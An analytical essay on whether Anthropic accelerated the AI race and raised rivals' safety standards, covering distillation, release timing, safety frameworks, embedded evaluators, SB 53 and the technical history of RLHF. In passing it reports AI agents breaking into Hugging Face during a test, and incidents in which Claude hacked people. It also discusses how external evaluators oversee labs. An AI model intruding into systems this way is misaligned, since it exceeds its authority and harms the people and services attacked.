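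Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually better, model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within a day.

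If Anthropic's figures are right, Claude contributed to models built by Anthropic's Chinese rivals. But a developer that switches so quickly to the best source would probably switch to another if that one disappeared. OpenAI had made a similar accusation about its own models a year earlier, so Chinese developers could have relied more on GPT or Gemini. Anthropic's counterfactual effect is then only the difference between learning from Claude and learning from the next best model. That difference could still be large in programming, where Claude was often the strongest model.

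An engineer at one of the Chinese companies could produce better evidence by training two copies of a model, one with Claude's outputs and one with the same number of examples from another lab, and comparing them. Failing that, researchers could check whether Chinese models fell further behind after Anthropic blocked accounts, although developers who lose one set of accounts tend to open another.

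People also disagree about how to describe the practice. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, expresses sympathy for the Chinese labs that publish their models and finds the label "distillation attackers" hard to take seriously. His view of the label is compatible with Zarkesh's view of the acceleration.

Distillation helps followers catch up more than it advances the frontier. It can still affect the leaders' speed, because American companies often cite China as a reason not to slow down. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Claude's outputs saved Chinese developers a hypothetical two months, the longest pause American labs could take without losing the lead would be two months shorter.

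### Pressure on OpenAI and Google

The clearest sign of pressure is OpenAI's reported response to rumours of an unreleased Anthropic chatbot. In November 2023 Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* that the rumours had spread inside OpenAI in the autumn of 2022, and that OpenAI's leaders then told staff to launch a chatbot of their own within weeks. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. Months before the *Atlantic* report, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Core Views* had given a 30% chance that ChatGPT existed largely because someone had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude.

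Another participant objected that OpenAI chose to release ChatGPT, and that no wave of excitement would have followed if both companies had kept their chatbots private. This is a good argument about blame but fails as an argument about causes, because OpenAI could be responsible for the release and still have hurried because of Anthropic. If the reporting is accurate, holding Claude back did less to prevent a race than Anthropic hoped, because hearing that the model existed was enough to make a rival hurry. But the reporting relies on unnamed employees and doesn't establish when OpenAI would otherwise have launched. OpenAI also had other reasons to expect competing chatbots, including from Google.

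The public evidence for later years is mostly testimony and dates. According to Fortune (2026), Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said when he resigned that the companies were more focused on beating each other and their global competitors than on safety. Fortune also reported that he described Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would act as responsibly. His account is useful evidence of Anthropic's motives, but weaker evidence of how OpenAI would have behaved if Google had been its only rival.

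The table sets five of Anthropic's main releases beside those of its two largest rivals.

| Anthropic release | Last Gemini language model before it | Next main OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3, 4 March 2024 | 1.5 Pro, 18 days earlier | GPT-4o, 70 days later |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 June 2024 | 1.5 Flash, 37 days earlier | o1 preview, 84 days later |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025 | 2.0 Pro, 19 days earlier | GPT-4.5, 3 days later |
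| Claude 4, 22 May 2025 | 2.5 Flash update, 2 days earlier | GPT-5, 77 days later |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | 3 Pro, 6 days earlier | GPT-5.2, 17 days later |

OpenAI followed Anthropic after 50 days on average, but it releases models so often that this need not have been a reaction. Between November 2023 and December 2025, it released a main model every 96 days on average: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, the two versions of o1, GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. From a random day in that period, the average wait for the next one was 59 days. This is more than half of 96 because a random day is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. With only five cases, chance could easily produce a difference of nine days.

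The individual dates also give the critics little support. OpenAI announced GPT-4.5 three days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is too short a time to train such a model, so Anthropic's release can at most have changed the announcement date. In two other cases, OpenAI may have been responding to Google. It presented GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, and reporters linked Altman's "code red" memo to staff, sent before GPT-5.2, mainly to Google's Gemini 3. Google also launched shortly before Anthropic in most of these cases, so the same reasoning would imply that Anthropic was reacting to Google.

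But comparing release dates can't rule out that Anthropic sped up its rivals. A rival can respond by moving researchers, buying chips or cutting a month of testing, and still release its model on the planned day. Constant pressure also wouldn't show up around particular launches. If competition from Anthropic made OpenAI and Google work 5% faster from the start of 2024 to the end of 2026, they would have done in 36 months what would otherwise have taken 37.8, a gain of nearly two months. That is comparable to Anthropic's whole direct lead, and nobody could detect it from a list of release dates.

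The goal of recursive self-improvement didn't come from Anthropic. OpenAI already wanted AI to do research in July 2023, when it announced a plan to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and Claude was still weak at programming. Anthropic could still have made the goal more urgent, because its programming tools showed how useful such systems were and earned a lot of money. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had by mid-July 2026 had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. A rival that suspected this would have had good reason to move faster.

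Planning documents could settle the matter if they showed that OpenAI or Google moved people and chips from other projects to automated research because of Claude. Zarkesh writes of having had hundreds of conversations since leaving, including with employees of other labs, and may well have heard this from people in a position to know. Until some of them say so publicly, the pressure seems likely but its size is unknown.

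### The case against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of warning that recursively self-improving AI could escape human control while it "races to build it first", and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. The Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that the center led the effort. They also report that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week.

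The number of signatures is poor evidence that Anthropic sped up its rivals. The statement's signatories accuse Anthropic of racing, but a lab can race without changing anyone else's speed, and the statement contains no baseline or estimate of the acceleration in months. The signatories share the belief that Anthropic's image is misleading, but they disagree about how fast AI should advance. They include the heads of several groups that campaign for a pause, as well as Guillaume Verdon, who is best known for arguing that AI should advance faster.

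Nate Soares, who signed the statement and is president of Yudkowsky's institute, made a more developed argument in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026). He writes that AI companies excuse themselves by saying they "can't stop the train" but can race more safely than the competition. Soares is unsure whether that could justify building something that threatens everyone's life, but he insists that anyone who takes on the job has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances.

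This is a sound objection to the way labs often use replaceability. A company that says its rivals would race anyway treats their behaviour as fixed, though it can influence them more than almost anyone else can. Since 2023, Anthropic could have used its fame and money to get governments to slow everyone down. Zarkesh also thinks that Anthropic's suspicion of its competitors and of China has hampered cooperation. If so, part of its effect on the race was to prevent agreements, and agreements that never happened are even harder to date than models.

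Remmelt Ellen, who has helped run the training programme AI Safety Camp, makes the boldest claim about timing. He guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. He holds Amodei's circle responsible for much of that, because it scaled up GPT-2 and GPT-3 and then competed at Anthropic. He thinks either of these did more damage than anything the group did later could make up for.

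Most of the evidence that Anthropic made its rivals move faster concerns work at OpenAI before 2021. That work would still count against the people who did it, but not against the decision to found Anthropic, which took some of the best scaling researchers away from the leading lab. Ellen's baseline is that these people should have looked at GPT-1, refused to go on, and sought allies to stop others from scaling. That is a fair standard for judging what they ought to have done, but using it to estimate what would have happened assumes that the alliance would have succeeded against Google, which was already training larger transformers.

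### Would the others have raced anyway?

Anthropic's defenders usually answer that ChatGPT would have started a race with or without a third lab. This is hard to deny, since Google, Microsoft and Meta all committed more to AI after ChatGPT, and none of them needed Claude as a reason. Without Anthropic, OpenAI would still have faced competition from Google, which had more money and chips than Anthropic has ever had.

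However, the reply shows only that a race would have happened without Anthropic, while the critics' best argument is that Anthropic made it faster. A third competitor can make the other two move faster, and Anthropic often led the market for programming tools. It is reasonable to think that adding a third serious competitor mattered less than adding a second would have, but not that it made no difference.

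The blogger Scott Alexander offers a defence that accepts some acceleration. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) criticises the view that careful labs must "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" whether or not anyone follows. Alexander would prefer a global pause, but if nobody can get one, he wants the labs that take the dangers seriously to be as far ahead as possible, so that they can stop just short of superintelligence and use their lead for safety research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that people need an exceptionally good reason to help build something that might kill everyone, and that public resignations and warnings could improve the odds of both plans. Buterin objects that the plan is equivalent to crude nationalism about AI, since each side believes the good people must get there first.

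The short leads weaken both Alexander's argument and the critics'. If Anthropic is only a month ahead, it has done little to advance the frontier directly, but it also has only a month to spend on safety before a rival overtakes it. A six-month lead would make both the plan and the charge of acceleration more plausible. A critic can consistently say that Anthropic sped up the race without gaining a lead, but only by arguing that it put pressure on rivals or that they learned from it.

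A lab could slow down to partly test whether its rivals respond to it. Geoffrey Irving describes a plan for this in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), in which one company stops its capabilities research, moves the staff to safety and products, and resumes if the others don't follow. Irving, who once argued for scaling at DeepMind and has now signed the statement against Anthropic, accepts that the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence.

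Anthropic's delay from November to January is a small, unplanned version of this test. If OpenAI and Google also put off training runs in early 2027, that would be some evidence that they had been hurrying because of Anthropic. If they carry on as before, they may have been racing each other all along, or they may have seen a chance to get ahead. They learned of the delay only on 30 November, partway through it, and six weeks may be too short for a company to change its training plans.

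## Whether Anthropic raised safety standards at other labs

Anthropic's main defence against the charge that it made other labs hurry is that it also made them more careful. Amodei's race-to-the-top theory is a causal claim with three steps. First, a frontier lab adopts a safety practice that takes money or time. Second, customers, staff or governments see that a leading company can sustain the practice and come to expect it from every lab. Third, rivals adopt it too, because they would otherwise lose business, employees or political goodwill.

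### Amodei's defence and Calvin's list

In October 2026 the press obtained a draft federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, thought Anthropic's response to the criticism that followed missed the point, and he listed nine things the company had done that worried him. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amodei replied with nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer.

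Amodei's clearest example was Claude Mythos. Anthropic had models of this class in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. He thinks Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. He also cited Anthropic's strict filters on biological questions, its part in California's AI safety law SB 53, its refusal to sell to Chinese companies, and its clash with the US Department of Defense. The rest of his examples were its support for export controls, its long safety reports, an essay proposing regulation, and a gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

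Four of Calvin's items concerned growth: an in-house chip team, deals for $500 billion of computing, Claude's leading role in 26% of AI development tasks, and heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research. Two concerned weaker safety policies. The last three were a letter to Congress that played down incidents in which Claude had hacked people, a comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and the draft bill itself, which would have overridden parts of state law. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei called the first four ordinary business that predated his call to slow down. He defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility and agreed that Anthropic could have handled the last three better.

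Almost everything on both lists is about Anthropic's own conduct. Even if Amodei is right about every item on his list, he has shown that Anthropic adopts burdensome practices but not that its rivals follow.

Two of his examples count against the second step. He says that rivals sometimes use the biological filters as a selling point against Anthropic, so some customers apparently prefer a less careful supplier. And when Anthropic refused to lift its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" (Dubach, 2026, *Two Anthropics*). A judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but a rival watching the dispute would be unlikely to conclude that customers reward such limits.

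### Who went first

The table gives the dates for several practices that more than one lab has adopted.

| Practice | First | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Anthropic, 19 September 2023 | OpenAI, 18 December 2023 | 90 days |
| Safety framework | Anthropic, 19 September 2023 | Google DeepMind, 17 May 2024 | 241 days |
| Promise of embedded evaluators | Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI, 12 September 2026 | About a day |
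| Announcement of embedded evaluators | Anthropic, 15 October 2026 | OpenAI, 16 November 2026 | 32 days |
| Plan for federal regulation | OpenAI, June 2026 | Anthropic, June 2026 | 8 days |
| Pretraining loss figures | OpenAI, 22 November 2026 | Anthropic, 4 December 2026 | 12 days |

The order in every row is consistent with imitation, but also with governments pressing all the labs at once, the labs listening to the same advisers, or each lab reaching the idea separately.

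### Safety frameworks

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy consists of if-then commitments. If a model reaches a given level of capability, such as being able to help make biological weapons, the company must have stricter safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework have the same basic structure, with different risk categories and thresholds. Anthropic (2026) counts this as a success and says both rivals adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months", though DeepMind took almost eight months. Even Mowshowitz, a frequent critic, credits the policy for both frameworks in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

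Some other labs surely adopted safety frameworks partly in imitation of Anthropic. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with similar frameworks and say that many modelled theirs on Anthropic's.

The idea of a responsible scaling policy didn't come from Anthropic alone. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined the company and led the policy's third version, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he worked with METR in 2023 to develop the basic idea and pitch it. METR published its own explanation of the idea a week after Anthropic's policy. If Anthropic had not existed, the same people could have taken the idea to OpenAI, which had already let METR's staff test GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before its release. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he was not entirely independent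 of the company, but METR also had its own relationships with other labs.

Governments were also pressing labs to adopt safety policies. Before its AI summit in November 2023, Britain asked the leading companies to publish theirs. On 26 October, less than a week before the summit opened, OpenAI announced that it was working on one. DeepMind published its framework four days before the next summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by February 2025.

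That deadline gives a rough upper limit on Anthropic's effect. If OpenAI and DeepMind would otherwise have waited until then, Anthropic brought OpenAI's framework forward by about 14 months and DeepMind's by about nine. The true figures are probably much smaller, since both companies were under pressure well before the deadline. But the governments in Seoul found it easier to ask for frameworks because three leading labs already had one, so without Anthropic the promise might have been later or vaguer. A reasonable guess is that Anthropic brought each rival's framework forward by a few months and influenced the content more than the timing.

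The case also doesn't fit Amodei's claim that the race to the top works far better when the lab setting the example is at the frontier. When Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, its best model, Claude 2, was weaker than GPT-4. OpenAI was still ahead when it produced its own framework three months later.

Dubach suggests testing the theory by comparing how fast safety practices and capabilities spread. OpenAI took 93 days to follow Anthropic's release of computer use and 90 days to follow its scaling policy. Google took 50 days to follow the computer use release and 241 to follow the policy. Four numbers are too few to support a firm conclusion, but in this sample safety practices spread no faster overall than capabilities, even though a policy document is much easier to produce than a model that can operate a computer.

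### Embedded evaluators

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for anyone else. Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September, the weekend the essay came out. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes this as a response to Anthropic's pledge.

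OpenAI had another reason to promise something, because in July its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that outsiders who see only the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. METR was again a shared adviser. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models.

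These causes explain why OpenAI was ready to accept evaluators, but not why Altman made his promise that weekend, when the attack was already weeks old. Imitation is the best explanation for the promise's timing and wording, since Altman also offered "employee-like access".

OpenAI might well have announced something similar to its November programme without Anthropic. Both companies had by then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented its programme as fulfilling the accord and didn't mention Altman's promise.

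Its terms were also weaker than promised. Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, but kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI signed up four organisations for narrower jobs. Apollo has a team of six for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement that Mowshowitz thinks looks much like contract work.

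Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantial conversation with any employee it hasn't pre-approved. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

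Anthropic's example probably led Altman to make a strong promise, but the programme that followed was weaker and had other causes as well. How much that programme matters depends partly on whether Anthropic's own version works. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it can't, because METR has too few staff, it has close social ties to Anthropic, and Anthropic can revoke its authority at any time.

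By working with both companies, METR may still do more to raise standards than either company does by example. An evaluator that works for several labs can ask each for the best terms another has granted. When Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's November assessment, METR had the right to disclose this and to say whether the redactions affected important findings. Apollo obtained a similar right from OpenAI.

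### OpenAI goes first

OpenAI took the lead on disclosure in November 2026 with *Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, 2026), which gave a history of the pretraining loss of OpenAI's base models on the company's own code, which the models had not seen before. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a model with a loss of 2.0 has a perplexity of about 7.4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven or eight equally likely tokens.

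Eight days later, according to The Next Web, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and suggested perplexity as the measure. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, by then at Anthropic, published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He offered to collaborate but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

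Anthropic is unlikely to have chosen a measure it considers so flawed if OpenAI hadn't used it first, so Kaplan's reply is close to what process tracing calls smoking-gun evidence of OpenAI's influence. The reply is also a notable change for a company that had redacted so much of METR's evidence a month earlier, though the redacted material may have been of a different kind.

The baseline matters here as well, because without Anthropic both disclosures might be missing. Amodei called on the industry to slow down in September, and if he hadn't, OpenAI might not have been looking for a standard to measure against in November.

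Still, the episode suggests that labs can push each other towards openness without a safety-focused company leading them. Anthropic had faced such pressure before, when Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, publicly criticised its tests for whether its models could automate AI research.

OpenAI and Anthropic probably developed their June 2026 plans for federal regulation in parallel. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) dates Anthropic's plan eight days after OpenAI's. Anthropic proposed a testing regime similar to the one for aircraft, which it is unlikely to have worked out in that time. Both companies were trying to influence the same Congress.

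### Would SB 53 have passed anyway?

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in the law when supporting regulation was politically dangerous, and that it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

The timing is weak evidence that Anthropic's endorsement of California's SB 53 was decisive. The company endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, the legislature passed it on 13 September, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September. A year earlier, the legislature had passed a tougher bill, SB 1047, despite opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta, but Newsom vetoed it. Anthropic had asked for changes to weaken that bill and then said only that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

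The legislature was therefore willing to act without Anthropic, so Anthropic's impact depends on whether it helped change the governor's mind. After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts, who in June 2025 recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Scott Wiener, the sponsor of SB 53, then rewrote the bill to match their recommendations. Newsom would have found it awkward to veto a bill based on his own experts' advice. Support from a leading lab must have helped counter the argument that the law would drive AI companies out of California, and Anthropic may have done more in private. But SB 53 would probably have become law without Anthropic's support.

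Anthropic had more influence through its scaling policy. Karnofsky observes that regulators find it much easier to require what developers already do. By 2025 most of the companies that SB 53 covers had frameworks, so the law required little that was new to them. If none had published one, Wiener would have had to invent the requirement, and the companies could have called it unworkable. How much of this Anthropic caused depends on whether the frameworks would have existed without it, and the summits and METR would probably have produced some of them by 2025.

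The law can still make it harder for companies to abandon the safety frameworks they already have. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework, but this also gives companies a reason to promise less. Calvin complains that Anthropic was the first to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its scaling policy, with no binding provisions on the models it uses internally. Anthropic says much of that document evolved from practices it had followed for years.

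Some critics think Anthropic's net effect on regulation is negative. *What could be more topical on the EAF* urges Anthropic's employees to ask why the company consistently opposes rules that would slow everyone down. Anthropic's leaked draft bill gave such critics new evidence. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports the response from Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. Cimino said that any override of state law should be narrow and that Anthropic would revise the wording. He also explained that the bill's risk threshold came directly from California law. Karnofsky had hoped that voluntary practices would become a floor for regulation. The draft bill could instead have made a compromise that Californian politicians reached in 2025 the national standard and left states less room to go further.

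### What the third scaling policy removed

Anthropic released the third version of its scaling policy on 24 February 2026. The previous version implied that the company would stop developing and deploying models if it couldn't keep their risks acceptably low. The new version drops this and sets out safeguards only one capability level ahead instead of two. Protection against theft of the models by hostile states is now only a recommendation for the whole industry. The new version also drops the requirement that, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risks.

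In return, Anthropic promised a public roadmap of safety goals and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard. They had doubted that the company would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep.

Karnofsky says the old policy was distorting Anthropic's judgement. The company's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to have the required security ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years. Everyone therefore felt pressure to conclude that the models had not reached the thresholds. He also doubts that a pause would have inspired others, because some companies not far behind would have treated it as an opportunity.

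Karnofsky credits Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy with making the company's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic says some rivals have since added similar filters. Companies could add these filters without losing their place at the frontier. If a safety practice could make a company fall behind, Karnofsky expects rivals to take advantage instead of following. This is a serious concession about the "race to the top", the idea that competition leads labs to match each other's safety practices.

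The new policy also changes how Anthropic responds to its rivals. Suppose three labs have safeguards of strength 4, 3 and 2. Under the old policy's escape clause, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. If every lab used such a clause, all three could end up at 2. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to try seriously to match any competitor whose safeguards are more effective, if the cost is similar. If every lab did that, all three would end up at 4. But none would go to 5 unless one moved first, and Anthropic now says it will adopt the costlier safeguards only if others do too or if it has a clear lead.

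Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding the reports and roadmaps. Karnofsky hopes that they will copy the reports and roadmaps too. He thinks little would be lost if they dropped their promises to pause, because he doesn't believe any of them would keep such a promise.

Conditional commitments had spread well before the third version of Anthropic's policy. METR's original description of scaling policies, in September 2023, already suggested a clause allowing a company to continue if less careful rivals were pressing ahead. Anthropic's first policy included a very narrow version of this clause, for an "extreme emergency", and its second broadened it in October 2024. In February 2025 DeepMind wrote that its own safeguards might depend on whether the rest of the industry adopted similar ones. OpenAI added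 a similar clause in April. Anthropic's 2024 revision may have encouraged both rivals, but all three companies had METR's suggestion to draw on and the same fear of falling behind. DeepMind had been describing its own safeguards in much the same way for a year by the time Anthropic turned its strictest ones into recommendations for the industry.

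## Whether RLHF made AI useful sooner than it would have been

AI companies teach their models to refuse dangerous requests largely with methods that grew out of RLHF. Critics say RLHF also made language models good enough to sell, and so set off the rush of money and talent that followed ChatGPT. OpenAI did use RLHF in ChatGPT, but people compare this with two alternatives. In one, OpenAI trains ChatGPT by supervised fine-tuning alone, and RLHF's impact depends on how much worse the chatbot would have been. In the other, safety researchers never work on RLHF at all, and its impact also depends on how soon somebody else would have developed it.

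### The method step by step

Developers usually start with a pretrained model that they have already fine-tuned on good examples. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, describes hiring about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

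Next, the developers use these comparisons to fit the scoring model, called a reward model. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, and a person preferred y₁ to y₂, the loss for that pair is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. Suppose y₁ scores 1.5 and y₂ scores 0.5. The reward model then predicts a σ(1) chance, about 73%, that a person will prefer y₁. The loss is 0.31 if the person did prefer it, but would be 1.31 if the person had chosen y₂. Training lowers the average loss over all the comparisons.

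Finally, the developers train the language model against these scores by reinforcement learning. InstructGPT used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It maximises the average value of

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the original model gave to it, and β sets the strength of a penalty for drifting away from the original. If β is 0.1 (an invented value) and training has made a response 100 times as likely as before, the penalty is 0.1 × log 100, or about 0.46 points of reward. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards strange text that gets high scores only because nobody ever judged anything like it.

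### From backflips to language models

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, first made reinforcement learning from human feedback work with modern neural networks. People watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the one that better fitted a short description of the task. The programs did not receive the score that normally guides reinforcement learning. On eight simulated robotics tasks, programs trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched programs that received the score. Seven Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, with mixed results. One program never got past the first level of Q*bert, but another beat ordinary reinforcement learning at a racing game, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

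The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of someone's time. A good backflip is easy to recognise, but it is hard to write a scoring rule for one. But they had to keep collecting comparisons throughout training. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, one Pong-playing agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up endless rallies.

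Other researchers had been publishing work on reinforcement learning from human ratings since at least 2011, and Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as one from 2012. Their contribution was to make that approach work on much harder tasks with little human time.

At the time, Christiano hoped to have a version for language models by the middle of 2018. A prototype he had built with Alec Radford in 2017 wasn't promising enough to scale up. OpenAI's team, by then led by Geoffrey Irving, didn't finish its first language project until 2019. The method seems to have needed better language models before it was much use, which limits how much sooner an early start on RLHF could have led to products.

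### InstructGPT

In early 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported that people preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model, the same size as GPT-3, in 85% of comparisons with GPT-3, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. On tasks such as summarising, where the response should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT's responses included made-up information 21% of the time and GPT-3's 41%. The reinforcement learning used less than 2% as much computation as GPT-3's pretraining.

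Some readers saw InstructGPT's commercial importance immediately. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a short reaction written soon after the paper's publication, predicted that the work would be "a big deal" and recommended it even to researchers who cared only about capabilities.

The right baseline for judging RLHF, however, is GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on examples that the contractors wrote, rather than the original GPT-3. A model that continues a question with more questions will lose to almost any model that answers it, however the second model was trained. InstructGPT won about 73% of comparisons against the fine-tuned baseline. This is a clear improvement, but a good part of InstructGPT's advantage over the original GPT-3 came from the supervised step, which took only about a twelfth as much computation as the reinforcement learning.

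OpenAI was also already offering a supervised version. Most of InstructGPT's training prompts came from customers trying an earlier model, which OpenAI had trained only on demonstrations. The company later disclosed that text-davinci-002, its best instruction-following model on sale for most of 2022, had not gone through reinforcement learning either. OpenAI had fine-tuned it on human demonstrations and on model outputs that people had rated 7 out of 7. Outsiders couldn't easily tell this from using the model, and a widely read essay that blamed RLHF for its lack of variety had to be corrected.

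That training method still used people's judgments of the model's outputs, so it shows that OpenAI could sell a useful model without reinforcement learning, but not that it could have done so without human feedback.

### What could have taken its place

Google researchers and an open collaboration called BigScience each published a supervised alternative to RLHF in the autumn of 2021, before InstructGPT. Their models, FLAN and T0, were trained on large collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on both collections, and InstructGPT beat the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. They attributed the gap to the academic collections, which consisted mostly of tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted, while writing and brainstorming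 made up 57%. Any company with paying customers could have noticed the same mismatch and hired people to write better examples.

Written feedback is another substitute. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes a method in which a person writes what is wrong with a response, the model writes several improved versions, and researchers fine-tune it on the version that best reflects the feedback. Only large models could do the rewriting. In a test of removing offensive words from a sentence, the smallest GPT-3 succeeded about 1% of the time and the largest 38.5%. Such alternatives would therefore have become more practical as models grew, whether or not anyone had worked on RLHF.

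The strongest evidence for plain supervised fine-tuning came from LIMA, a May 2023 project led by researchers at Meta. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no reinforcement learning or preference data. People judged its responses at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, in 65%. Adding 30 example conversations greatly improved its performance in longer chats. LIMA's examples came mostly from internet forums and the researchers themselves. Many other supervised models that year had learned from ChatGPT's outputs, so they aren't evidence of what would have been possible without it.

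LIMA did less well on safety. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, which would be a poor record for a product with millions of users. It also had the advantage of coming after ChatGPT, when people already knew what a good assistant sounded like.

Other substitutes keep the comparisons but drop the reinforcement learning. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Stanford researchers published the same month. For a given reward model, the objective with the drift penalty has an exact solution, in which π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β). Turning this around gives the reward as β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's, so the pairwise loss becomes

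loss = −log σ(β log[π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x)])

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses a loss that developers can minimise directly, as in supervised training, without a separate reward model. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes a later method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, that requires only a label for whether a given output was desirable. But DPO is weak evidence that developers could have done without RLHF in 2022, because it was derived from the RLHF objective. Without RLHF, somebody would have had to find another way to derive it.

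### How much reinforcement learning adds

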